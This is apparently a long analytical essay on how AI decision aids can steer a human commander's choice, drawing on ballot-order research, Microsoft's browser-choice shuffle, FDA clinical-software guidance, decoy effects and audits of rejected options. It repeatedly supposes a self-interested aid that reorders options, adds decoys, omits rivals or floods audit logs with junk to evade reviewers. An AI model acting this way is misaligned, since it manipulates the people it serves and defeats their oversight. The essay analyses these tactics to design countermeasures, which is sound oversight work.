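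Even when the options are fully shuffled for each voter, people asked to rank them may choose a ranking by the pattern it makes on the ballot. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, ran survey experiments on elections in Oakland and Alaska, with a fresh random order for each question. About 91 percent of the tests showed no significant advantage or disadvantage from a particular position. But many respondents seemed to fill in the grid by shape, for example by marking a straight diagonal. When respondents ranked the candidates in the same Alaskan race twice, 31 percent made the same pattern both times for the House race and 37 percent for the Senate race, although almost all of them had seen the names in a new order. With four candidates there are 24 possible patterns, so only about 4 percent would match by chance.

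When voters fill in ballots according to the position of the options, shuffling spreads those ballots evenly, so they favour no one, but they still dilute everyone else's. If 30 percent of ballots were filled in this way, a 10-point lead in first choices among the rest would shrink to 7 points overall.

### One chooser sees only one order

Suppose a commander picks a certain plan 50 percent of the time when it comes first of three and 35 percent of the time otherwise. An aid that always puts it first gets it approved in 50 decisions out of 100. If someone shuffles the list, the plan comes first a third of the time, and its share falls to

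(50 + 35 + 35) ÷ 3 = 40 percent.

These numbers could come from a commander who decides on the merits 85 times out of 100 and picks whichever option is listed first the other 15 times.

| Out of 100 decisions | Aid's plan wins on merit | Aid's plan wins because it is on top | Another plan wins because it is on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's plan always first | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Order shuffled | 35 | 5 | 10 |

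Shuffling gives the aid's preferred plan ten fewer approvals per 100 decisions, but position still settles 15 of them. This would matter much less in an election with rotated ballots. If 900 voters behaved this way, 135 would vote for the top name, but those votes would split evenly, 45 for each of the three candidates, and would not change who won. A commander who decides only once gets no such averaging, so chance can still determine which plan goes ahead, even though the aid can no longer use the order to steer the choice.

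Shuffling helps if the aid is self-interested, especially over many decisions, because a random order does not consistently favour more force. If the aid is honest, shuffling discards useful information. Suppose the aid's top plan is the best of the three 60 percent of the time. In the 15 decisions where the commander takes the plan listed first, the aid's order delivers the best plan 9 times on average, and a shuffled order delivers it only 5 times. If the aid's top plan is the best only 10 percent of the time, the aid's order delivers the best plan 1.5 times on average, and shuffling still delivers it 5 times. With three plans, the break-even point is one in three, so a flawed aid whose ranking is even slightly better than chance does more good than harm by keeping its order, at least for a commander who doesn't read to the end.

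The commander could keep the information in the ranking by looking at the scores beside the shuffled plans, but if the ranking was slanted, the scores would be too. Instead of shuffling everything, it seems better to me to keep the order when one plan is clearly ahead and shuffle only the plans that are nearly tied.

Plans A and B in the earlier scoring example tied at 6.5, so shuffling them would lose no information. But an aid that also writes the scores can get around this rule by turning a near-tie into a clear lead.

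Being listed first can also convey real information, as it does on ballots that list candidates by seniority or past results. Freeder and colleagues distinguish these from California's ballots, which list candidates in random order. A commander who knows that a list is in random order can stop reading meaning into it, so a shuffled list should be labeled as random.

### Microsoft's faulty shuffle

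A shuffle can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2009 Microsoft settled a European competition case by promising to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. Out-Law reported that the competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, named the random order of the browsers as one of the protections against bias towards Microsoft's own. The choice screen went to people in Europe whose default browser was Internet Explorer. On 2 March 2010, *The Browser Choice Screen for Europe* (Bowermaster, 2010) repeated on Microsoft's behalf that the browsers appeared in random order.

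Microsoft's code for shuffling five browsers should have put each one in each place about 20 percent of the time. DSL.sk, a Slovak technology site, noticed that it did not. Rob Weir then ran the code 10,000 times in Internet Explorer, as described in *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle* (2010).

| Place on the screen | Internet Explorer, Microsoft's code | Chrome, Microsoft's code | Internet Explorer, standard shuffle |
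|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 25.7% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 36.8% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 5.9% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 5.7% | 19.8% |

Microsoft's programmers had used a sorting routine, which compares items two at a time and arranges them according to the results. This works only if the results are consistent, so that if A goes before B and B before C, A also goes before C. Microsoft's code decided each comparison at random, so the final order depended partly on where each item had started and on how the browser implemented sorting. When Weir ran the code in Firefox, Safari came last 53 percent of the time and Internet Explorer only 6 percent.

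The standard method, the Fisher–Yates shuffle, dates from 1938. One version picks one of the five items at random for the last place, then one of the remaining four for the place before it, and so on. This makes all 120 possible orders equally likely. The last column of the table shows Weir's test of the shuffle.

The error mostly pushed Microsoft's own browser to the end of the row, and Weir attributed it to inexperience rather than intent. Microsoft confirmed that it had changed the code, according to ITPro's *Microsoft tweaks browser ballot*, and Weir had seen the correction by 6 March.

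Ordinary users could not have found the fault because each saw the screen only once, but outsiders found it by loading the page repeatedly. Weir suggested loading it 20 times. A fair shuffle would put Internet Explorer last in at least 10 of the 20 trials in only about one of every 400 such tests. A headquarters could run the same test on its own system, or log the orders the system shows and check that each kind of plan reaches the top about equally often.

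Faulty draws also happen in elections. Economist Darren Grant found occasional irregularities in Texas and West Virginia primaries, where state law requires a random ballot order, according to Sam Houston State University's *SHSU Research Suggests Potential Bias In Election Ballots* (2020). The Center for Civic Design recommends bingo cages and lottery-ball machines over software because onlookers can watch them work.

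An AI aid that shuffles the options itself can reshuffle them until the order favours the one it is promoting. If it writes the descriptions after the shuffle, it can give that option a stronger description when it lands at the bottom. A separate program should therefore shuffle the options after the aid has finished writing, and the screen should omit labels such as "Option 1" that reveal the original order.

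Microsoft later left the choice screen out of an update to Windows 7 from May 2011 to July 2012, and 15 million users never saw it. The European Commission fined the company €561 million (*Antitrust*, 2013). Outsiders had caught the uneven shuffle at about the time the screen appeared, but the missing screen went uncorrected for 14 months, even though Microsoft had to report to the Commission every year.

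### Checks for someone who decides once

A single chooser, such as a headquarters, cannot rotate the list across thousands of voters, but it can still check whether the order affected its choice. Direct trials of such checks seem to be lacking, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic.

One check is to show two staff officers the same plans, with a different plan at the top of each list, and have each officer write down a choice before they talk. If they pick the same plan, at least one chose a plan that was not at the top of their list.

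Suppose both officers would choose the same plan on the merits, that plan is at the top of neither list, and each officer has a 15 percent chance of slipping and choosing the top plan instead. If one slips, the two disagree and know to look again. If both slip, they still disagree, because their lists have different plans at the top. Had they seen the same order, two slips would have led them to agree on the wrong plan. This would happen in about 2 decisions out of 100 if the slips were independent (0.15 × 0.15), and in as many as 15 if the same tiredness or hurry caused both.

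Most of the protection may therefore come from simply having a second officer. Giving them the options in different orders helps most when both are likely to slip at the same moment, as they might be at the end of the same long shift. The check also raises false alarms, since officers often disagree for good reasons. If the two then argue their cases aloud, the commander may favor whoever spoke last, so the commander should read both choices before hearing either officer.

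A commander working alone can look at the list twice, the second time in reverse, and see whether the choice changes. Atsusaka's survey is the closest thing to a trial of this. Respondents who marked the same pattern on two differently ordered lists ranked the same candidates differently each time, which the first list alone could not have shown. But a commander choosing among three plans will probably remember the first answer and may repeat it to be consistent. A second look would work better after a break or some other task.

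Asking the commander to hear every option before judging may not help if the briefing is spoken. Holbrook and colleagues found recency effects more often in questions that encouraged people to wait for all the answer choices than in questions that let them start thinking earlier. A written list lets the commander go back to the first plan, but it risks primacy effects.

A commander can compare the plans in pairs instead of choosing from one long list. With three plans, the screen can show A then B, B then C, and C then A, so that each plan comes first once and second once. A commander who always takes the plan shown first will choose each plan once, and this tie is a warning that position may have determined the choices. A commander with a firm preference for one plan will choose it both times it appears. Six plans would need 15 comparisons, so the method suits only a short list.

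## Does a list protect judgement better than a single recommendation?

If an aid gives the chooser only one recommendation to accept or reject, as the setter does in Romer and Rosenthal's model, there is no order of options to check. A list seems safer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built this idea into its policy on medical software, and doctors, companies and lawyers have argued about it since 2022.

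### Which medical software escapes regulation

Clinical decision support software helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient, for example by suggesting tests or drugs. If a program counts as a medical device, the FDA oversees it and may have to clear or approve it before sale. Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the guidance that the FDA publishes on the exemption, a program must meet four criteria:

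1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

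These criteria do not mention lists. The FDA introduced the idea in September 2022, when it explained how it read the third criterion. A program could qualify by offering a list of options, even a ranked one, but not if it produced "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which the FDA saw as directing professionals instead of supporting them. A program that listed the approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer could therefore escape regulation, while one that used the diagnosis and biopsy to name a single drug was a device.

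The FDA's reason was automation bias. In the agency's 2022 industry webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said that people who get a single specific output are more likely to accept it as correct without considering other information. The written guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, gives the same reason and adds that professionals may be less likely to look for more information.

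Under the policy, a company could still sell software that gave a single recommendation if the software met the requirements for medical devices. Offering a list was one of several conditions for avoiding those requirements, so the FDA was not claiming that lists are safe.

### The objection that the choice was artificial

The law firm Frier Levitt describes a common complaint that the rule forced developers to build "artificial choice" into tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best path. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good. Sidley also argued that Congress could not have seen automation bias as disqualifying, since all such software involves automation. MedTech Dive reported that an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the FDA to allow a single diagnosis or treatment pathway.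 Some companies, however, welcomed the clarity of the new guidance.

Critics also questioned the FDA's evidence on automation bias. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy asked what evidence the agency had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the FDA still cites only one article on the subject, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004.

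Simple arithmetic shows when the objection is right. Suppose doctors always accept a single recommendation, and it is right for 95 patients in 100. If the software shows a list instead, doctors will sometimes abandon the right treatment for another one. If they do this for 2 percent of those 95 patients, 1.9 patients miss out on the right treatment. To make up for that, the doctors would have to find the right treatment for at least 38 percent of the 5 patients for whom the recommendation was wrong.

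If the recommendation is right for only 60 patients in 100, doctors who abandon the right treatment 2 percent of the time will do so for 1.2 patients. They need to correct only 3 percent of the 40 errors to make up for that. A list is therefore most useful when the aid is weak or slanted. It also has to contain the right treatment. If it doesn't, the extra entries have the drawback without the benefit, unless the doctor thinks of the missing treatment unaided.

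The case for the rule is that a doctor usually can't tell whether a program is right 95 percent of the time or 60 percent. A developer may believe the higher figure and be wrong about a particular hospital's patients. A second option also gives the doctor something to compare the first with, and Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people judged a car less favourably when they saw another beside it. The doctor may also have information that the software lacks, such as a patient's fear of surgery, and can act on it more easily if an alternative is already on the screen.

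### The exception for a single appropriate option

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Software that gives a single specific output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

Cooley describes this as a change that lets software with a single recommendation count as a non-device. At a public briefing in March (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026), FDA officials said instead that such software still fails the criterion, but that the agency is choosing not to act on it. The result is the same for developers today, but Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA can withdraw this leniency if it sees a need.

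The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", and according to the National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The examples help a little. A program may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", which is a fairly strict test. But a program may assign a patient with chronic low back pain to one pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. Many doctors would presumably consider both reasonable for some of these patients.

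In practice the developer, or the software itself, will often be the first to decide that no alternative is worth listing. If the aid is honest and accurate, the exception keeps padding off the list. But a self-interested aid could use the exception to drop a rival option by rating it inappropriate, and the chooser would then see a single recommendation with an assurance that nothing else was worth showing.

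The wording of a program's output can also matter. In 2022 the FDA counted software as a device if it used a diagnosis and a biopsy to identify one chemotherapy drug. A new example in 2026 describes software that uses the same kinds of data to tell the doctor that the patient is in the group for which a particular chemotherapy drug is approved. The FDA considers that this program meets the third criterion outright, although the doctor may see only one drug's name in either case.

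### Where urgency fits in

Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria. Since 2026, the FDA has considered urgency only under the fourth. It argues that automation bias increases in an emergency because the professional has too little time to consider other information. Experiments on urgency and over-reliance have tested this claim. Lack of time mainly makes it harder to review the basis for a recommendation, which the fourth criterion covers. A longer list doesn't give the professional more time for that review, and it takes longer to read.

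The change also keeps urgent software out of the new exception, which covers only programs that meet every criterion except the third. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for the exception. If the same program predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, it remains a device. Gonzalez and Newberger doubt the move changes much in practice, since urgent software already counted as a device. The 6 January text still had a stray reference to urgency under the third criterion, but the reference is gone from the 29 January version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

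The FDA has never set a number of hours that makes a decision time-critical. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether developers could train an algorithm to predict further ahead, so that doctors would have time to read the relevant research. Brendan O'Leary of the FDA replied that there was no single cut-off because much depends on the condition and the setting. In 2026 the agency added that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not always fail.

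If a military regulator used the same criteria, a system that gave a commander two minutes to choose a strike would fail the fourth criterion, whether it listed one strike or ten. The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions as a device, so most of the scrutiny takes place before anyone has to decide in a hurry.

### What the aid still controls

A rule that requires a list still lets the aid select what goes on it. The FDA also accepts ranked lists, which can start with the option the aid would have recommended alone. A doctor who reads only the first line then gets much the same thing as a single recommendation.

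In one of the FDA's examples of acceptable software, the program works out which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to help the patient most, then lists the medicines available in that class. The doctor can choose among those medicines, but the software has already chosen the class, which may be the more important decision. Similarly, a targeting system could rule out waiting and list three strikes that differ only in the munition, leaving the commander to choose only the weapon.

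The FDA has not settled what counts as several options either. At the 2022 webinar, Haroon Hameed described software for back pain that would offer medication, a procedure or a brace. He asked whether this was enough to count or whether the options had to be of the same type. O'Leary answered that Hameed was "on the right track" but gave no general rule. A list with one option of each type might well give the doctor a more meaningful choice than a list of five similar pills.

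The fourth criterion offers some protection against a slanted presentation. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the data and methods behind a recommendation, along with the results of clinical tests. One of its model programs ranks chemotherapy drugs and shows the doctor the basis for the ranking and the studies that best match the patient. The FDA also recommends that the inputs not omit material information, but it does not ask developers to show which treatments the software left off the list.

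### Padding a list with decoys

If a rule requires several options, a decision aid can satisfy it by including options that nobody is meant to choose. These decoys can be worse than no extra options, because they can change how people compare the serious ones.

Plans A and B from the earlier scoring example tie when speed and civilian safety count equally. The aid could steer the commander toward A by adding either of two plans.

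| Plan | Speed | Civilian safety | Effect the aid hopes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | The aid's favourite |
| B | 5 | 8 | The serious rival |
| C | 8 | 3 | Makes A look good, because A is better on both counts |
| D | 10 | 1 | Makes A look moderate, because A now lies between B and D |

Plan C relies on the *attraction effect*, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated in 1982 in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, using choices among products such as beers and cars. People chose an option more often when the choices also included one that was clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. Standard theories of choice rule this out, because they assume that adding an option can't make people choose an existing one more often.

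Plan D relies on the *compromise effect*, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989 in *Choice Based on Reasons*. Products tended to gain support when they became the middle option. He also found that both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, perhaps because "it beats C on everything" and "it avoids the extremes" are easy reasons to give. Commanders have to answer for their decisions, which might make a decoy more effective on them.

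Later research casts doubt on how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the effect appeared when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts to produce it. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect the effect when people already have firm preferences or cannot easily see that the decoy is inferior.

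An experienced commander may well have firm preferences, which would help them resist decoys. But a decision aid that displays plans as rows of scores recreates the conditions under which the decoy effect has been most reliable. Decoys are therefore a plausible danger there, but probably a smaller one than leaving out plan B.

A simple program can flag any plan that scores worse than another on every criterion. It would flag plan C but not plan D, which really is the fastest of the four. An aid that writes its own scores could also keep plan C from being flagged by giving it a slight advantage on some minor criterion.

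### When a shorter list helps

A list can give the chooser too little, but people may also do better when an AI takes options away. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game about a fire in a forest of 100 tiles arranged in a grid. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile while the other fires could spread, aiming to save as many tiles as possible.

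An AI trained on the game scored each burning tile, and the system rescaled the scores to run from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best. The player could then choose only among tiles whose score was within a set distance, ε (epsilon), of the best. If four tiles score 1.00, 0.95, 0.70 and 0, an ε of 0.1 leaves the first two, and an ε of 0.35 adds the third. When ε is 1, the player can choose any burning tile, and when it is 0, the AI in effect makes the choice. The system also raised every score except the best by a small random amount, so that the lists changed smoothly as ε changed.

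Players did best with ε at about 0.1. They lost about 30 percent less forest than people who played without help, and 2.3 percent less than the AI playing alone. If unaided people lost 100 tiles over several games, the AI alone would lose about 72, and people choosing from its short lists would lose about 70, so most of the gain came from the AI. The extra gain is small but notable, because people improved on the AI's play despite being much worse at the game.

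Players could not choose a tile that the system had ruled out, so it did more than recommend. This worked because the AI and the players had the same goal. The next table applies the method to the commander whose ideal level of force is 40, with five feasible plans at 20, 45, 70, 85 and 95. One aid scores plans by how close they come to 40, and the other gives higher scores to plans that use more force. The table leaves out the random boost.

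| Width (ε) | Honest aid allows | Self-interested aid allows | Best plan for the commander under the self-interested aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 85, 95 | 85 |
| 0.35 | 20, 45 | 70, 85, 95 | 70 |
| 0.70 | 20, 45, 70 | 45, 70, 85, 95 | 45 |

With the honest aid, the commander can get the plan at 45 at every list width, and a narrow list prevents mistakes. But a narrow list from the self-interested aid removes exactly the plans the commander would prefer. The commander would rather do nothing, at 10, than accept a plan at 85 or 95, but the players had no option to refuse.

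Straitouri and colleagues also designed an algorithm to find the best width. It tries different values of ε, compares the results and concentrates on the most promising range. Because the possible values run from the AI deciding alone to the person deciding alone, the best width should on average do at least as well as either. If someone tested the self-interested aid this way and judged the results by the commander's own aims, the algorithm would select a wide list, which would be a useful warning about the aid.

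Such a test needs many repetitions and a score that everyone accepts. Straitouri and colleagues had 16,000 games and could count the surviving tiles. A headquarters may face a given kind of decision only a few times, and its staff may disagree afterwards about how well it went. The aid would also have to behave in the tests as it does in real operations. The researchers caution that they studied one toy game and that high-stakes uses would have to account for safety and fairness.

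The system faded the tiles it had ruled out but left them on the screen, so players could see what they were not allowed to choose. A commander reading a list of three plans usually lacks that advantage.

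## Does it help to see the options the aid rejected?

In the forest-fire game, players could see the tiles that the AI had ruled out. A headquarters could similarly show its commander the plans that the aid rejected. Recognising a good plan takes less effort than thinking of one, so this seems an easy way to recover a good plan that the aid wrongly rejected, provided that the rejected plans include one and someone looks closely enough to spot it.

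### Four ways to show rejected plans

The fullest way to show rejected options is to log every candidate the aid generated, with its scores and any rule that removed it. Investigators can use such a log months later, but a commander cannot read it while making a decision. At ten seconds each, the 1,197 rejects in the earlier strike example would take more than three hours to read.

A short list of rejected options, with reasons, fits on a screen. One entry might read "follow the target to open ground: no drone free after 15:00", and a staff officer could challenge it by finding a drone that is free then. However, the aid chooses which rejected options to list, and a self-interested aid would list those that deserved rejection and leave out the good ones.

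A headquarters can take that choice away by requiring the screen to show the best plan on some other measure. Suppose, as before, that the commander's ideal level of force is 40, the feasible plans are at 20, 45, 70, 85 and 95, and the aid lists only the last two. A standing rule adds the least forceful plan in the log, the one at 20, and the commander picks it. An aid that anticipated the rule would do better to list the plan at 45, because the commander would prefer the plan at 20 to anything above 60. So the rule can get the commander the best plan without anyone having to identify it, but it needs an accurate figure for how much force each plan uses.

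Finally, a separate program can pick rejected options at random for people to review. Lawyers do this when software sorts documents for a lawsuit, reading a random sample of the documents it discarded in what they call an elusion test.

### How much a random sample can find

A rejected plan was wrongly dropped if the commander would have preferred it to every plan shown. If 5 percent of the rejected plans were wrongly dropped, a random sample of 20 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. Each draw has a 95 percent chance of missing them, so the chance that all 20 miss is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

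| Share of rejects wrongly dropped | Sample of 20 contains one | Sample of 60 contains one | Reviewers notice one in the sample of 20, if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | 64% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 40% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 1% |

Finding no mistakes in a sample of the rejected options is only weak reassurance. Even if 14 percent of the aid's rejections were mistakes, about 5 percent of random samples of 20 would contain none.

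Sampling rejected options is better for detecting a bad aid than for correcting a particular decision. If only one of the 1,197 rejected strikes was worth considering, a sample of 20 would include it less than 2 percent of the time. But if reviewers sample 20 rejected plans from each of five decisions, and the aid was wrong to reject 5 percent of plans like these, the 100 plans would almost certainly include at least one wrongly rejected plan. Reviewers can also do this after the decisions are made, when they are under less time pressure.

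A self-interested aid could hide wrongly rejected plans from reviewers' sample by filling the log with junk. Suppose it wrongly rejected 60 of the 1,200 plans in the log. If it adds 10,800 hopeless candidates, the share of wrongly rejected plans falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the chance that a sample of 20 contains at least one falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent. Reviewers could respond by sorting the rejects into kinds, such as strikes, surveillance and waiting, and sampling from each. Someone other than the aid would have to do the sorting.

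### Half a century of environmental review

American federal agencies have long had to explain what they rejected. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, an agency must write an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or approves certain large projects. The Council on Environmental Quality (1978), a White House office, described alternatives as "the heart of the process" in its rules for these statements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required agencies to "rigorously explore and objectively evaluate all reasonable alternatives" and to give brief reasons for any they eliminated from detailed study. Opponents of a large dam could therefore read why the agency had dropped a smaller one and challenge the reason in court.

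Under 1981 guidance in the Federal Register, decision-makers were not to consider any alternative outside the range discussed in the documents. This kept officials from approving an option nobody had studied, but it also gave whoever drafted the range more control over the result.

Agencies could narrow the range of alternatives by how they wrote a project's statement of purpose, because an alternative counted as reasonable only if it served that purpose. If the stated purpose was to get more traffic across a river, the agency had to discuss tunnels and ferries, but if it was to build a four-lane bridge at a named street, the agency could truthfully reject both in a sentence.

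Courts put only loose limits on which options an agency can leave out. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the aviation agency had studied only two options in detail for a cargo hub at Toledo's airport: approving it and doing nothing. The appeals court accepted this, though it warned agencies against defining their aims so narrowly that only one option could meet them. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), another appeals court ruled against the Corps because it had assumed from the start that a single reservoir must supply two water users in Illinois, and so had never examined separate sources. Michael Smith (2007), in *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law*, found that agencies won 30 of 37 appeals court cases about alternatives between 1996 and 2005. Judges therefore found most of the challenged lists acceptable, but a list can meet that standard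 without containing the best option.

The documents also grew longer. In its 1978 rules, the council set a normal limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals, and warned that masses of background data tend to obscure the important issues. It later found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged more than 600 pages.

The Council on Environmental Quality's government-wide rules no longer exist. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the council had no authority to issue binding regulations, and President Trump ordered it in January 2025 to rescind them, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect that April, and its final rule (2026) confirmed the removal in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's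 own procedures are now the main framework. The National Environmental Policy Act still requires agencies to consider a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the proposal's "purpose and need", but not to explain what they eliminated.

Courts will also look less closely at which alternatives agencies study. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court upheld federal approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah. The dispute mainly concerned whether the agency had to study the effects of separate projects connected to the line, such as oil drilling. But Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review* reports that the Court also told judges to defer to agencies on which alternatives to study, as long as the choice falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The Cato Institute, which welcomed the decision, notes that the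 Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under this law.

The statement of purpose can rule out alternatives in advance, as the analyst's request for strikes did in the targeting example. If someone frames a request so that the alternatives fail, an aid can give a sound reason for rejecting each one. Environmental review at least had outside readers with a stake in the result and a judge to hear them, and both are missing when only the commander's own staff see the list of rejected options.

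### Do people catch more errors?

The experiment with the setting most like a headquarters found a benefit, but hardly any of it came from catching the adviser's mistakes. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose an uncrewed vehicle for each of 200 missions, with 25 seconds per choice. An automated adviser recommended Plan A over Plan B and was wrong a quarter of the time. For half the missions, a detailed display compared the two plans on speed, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and showed how the adviser had worked out each score. If the adviser had overlooked rain on the route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. The table covers the students who saw no rating of the adviser's confidence.

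| | Basic display | Detailed comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted Plan A when it was right | 85% | 91% |
| Chose Plan B when Plan A was wrong | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust in the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

Over 100 missions, the comparison would produce nearly five more correct choices, almost all because students accepted good advice more often. That gain is worthwhile if the aid is honest. The second row matters most if the aid is self-interested, and it barely changed even though the screen showed the evidence of each error.

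The recommendation may discourage people from checking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students a similar task and withheld the recommendation for half the missions. The students chose better and faster with a recommendation but were worse at judging whether the system's supporting information was accurate. People who audit the rejected options might therefore do better if those options are mixed with the listed plans, with no sign of which ones the aid preferred.

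Whether it helps depends largely on which alternative people see. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to pick the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. Some saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice, and others saw an explanation of why that choice was better than the one most people would have made. Both groups followed wrong advice 58 percent of the time, although those who saw the contrast felt they had more freedom to choose. The contrast group also learned more, scoring 47 percent on later questions without AI, compared with 39 percent for the other group.

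Buçinca and colleagues suggest a reason why the contrast didn't help people catch more errors. When the AI was wrong, the alternative shown beside its choice was even worse, so the comparison made the wrong answer look good. They designed the AI's errors this way for the experiment, but a self-interested aid could deliberately present a worse alternative as a decoy.

The best evidence that it helps comes from a small fact-checking study. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether difficult claims were true, with 16 people in each group. One group read an explanation from ChatGPT that gave its verdict, another read ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and a third read passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's single verdict was right and when it was wrong.

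| What people read | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Seeing arguments for both sides kept many people from wrong verdicts but led others away from right ones. By these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60 percent of the time, and this one was right 78 percent of the time. Showing both sides also did no better than showing the Wikipedia passages, though people needed about two and a half minutes per claim to read those, compared with one minute for the single explanation. The model was GPT-3.5, and its arguments for the wrong side sometimes contradicted themselves. Current models would probably do this less, which might make the false side harder to spot.

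A larger study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), found that people were about as accurate when they saw explanations for the AI's top two answers as when they saw one for only the top answer. About 100 people in each group judged product reviews or answered law-school admission questions. In the pilot, the second explanation made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but it also made the explanations less useful when the AI was right.

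Several studies found that explanations raised people's trust in an aid, or their agreement with it, more than their ability to tell good advice from bad. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, analysed 104 people's answers about a pancake robot and a rescue drone. Those who read why the machine did one thing instead of another trusted it more than those who read a full explanation, though the study did not test whether they could catch errors. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less sure that the machine had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

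In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that a richer display raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. The increase occurred because people followed the AI more often, and they became no better at telling good advice from bad.

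### Reasons, attention and the edge of the log

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. The aid's reasons for rejecting an option might therefore help more if people can check them. A program can recalculate "Expected deaths 11, ceiling 10" and a commander can overrule it, whereas "Unlikely to achieve the desired effect" is only the aid's opinion of its own decision. Even a checkable reason can mislead, since the estimate of 11 may also come from the aid. The aid might also have rejected a poor version of the plan, such as one that sends the target's pursuers by the slowest route. A headquarters could test for this by asking a human planner to try to make a few of the rejected plans work.

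Users have less to read when they ask about one alternative at a time. In Winikoff's example, an autonomous agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of that step contains six facts, but an explanation of why the agent used its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative, because a comparison with something they never expected may not help them. A commander could point to any rejected plan and ask what would have to change for it to make the list.

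Reading twenty sampled plans at three minutes each takes an hour, which a review team can spare more easily than a commander can. During the decision itself, a commander will probably examine at most one or two rejected plans properly, chosen by a fixed rule.

No display can show a plan the aid never generated. If the analyst asked only for strikes, the log may hold 1,197 rejected strikes and no plan to follow the target. A random sample of any size would then contain only strikes.

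## Does it help to set goals and weights before seeing any option?

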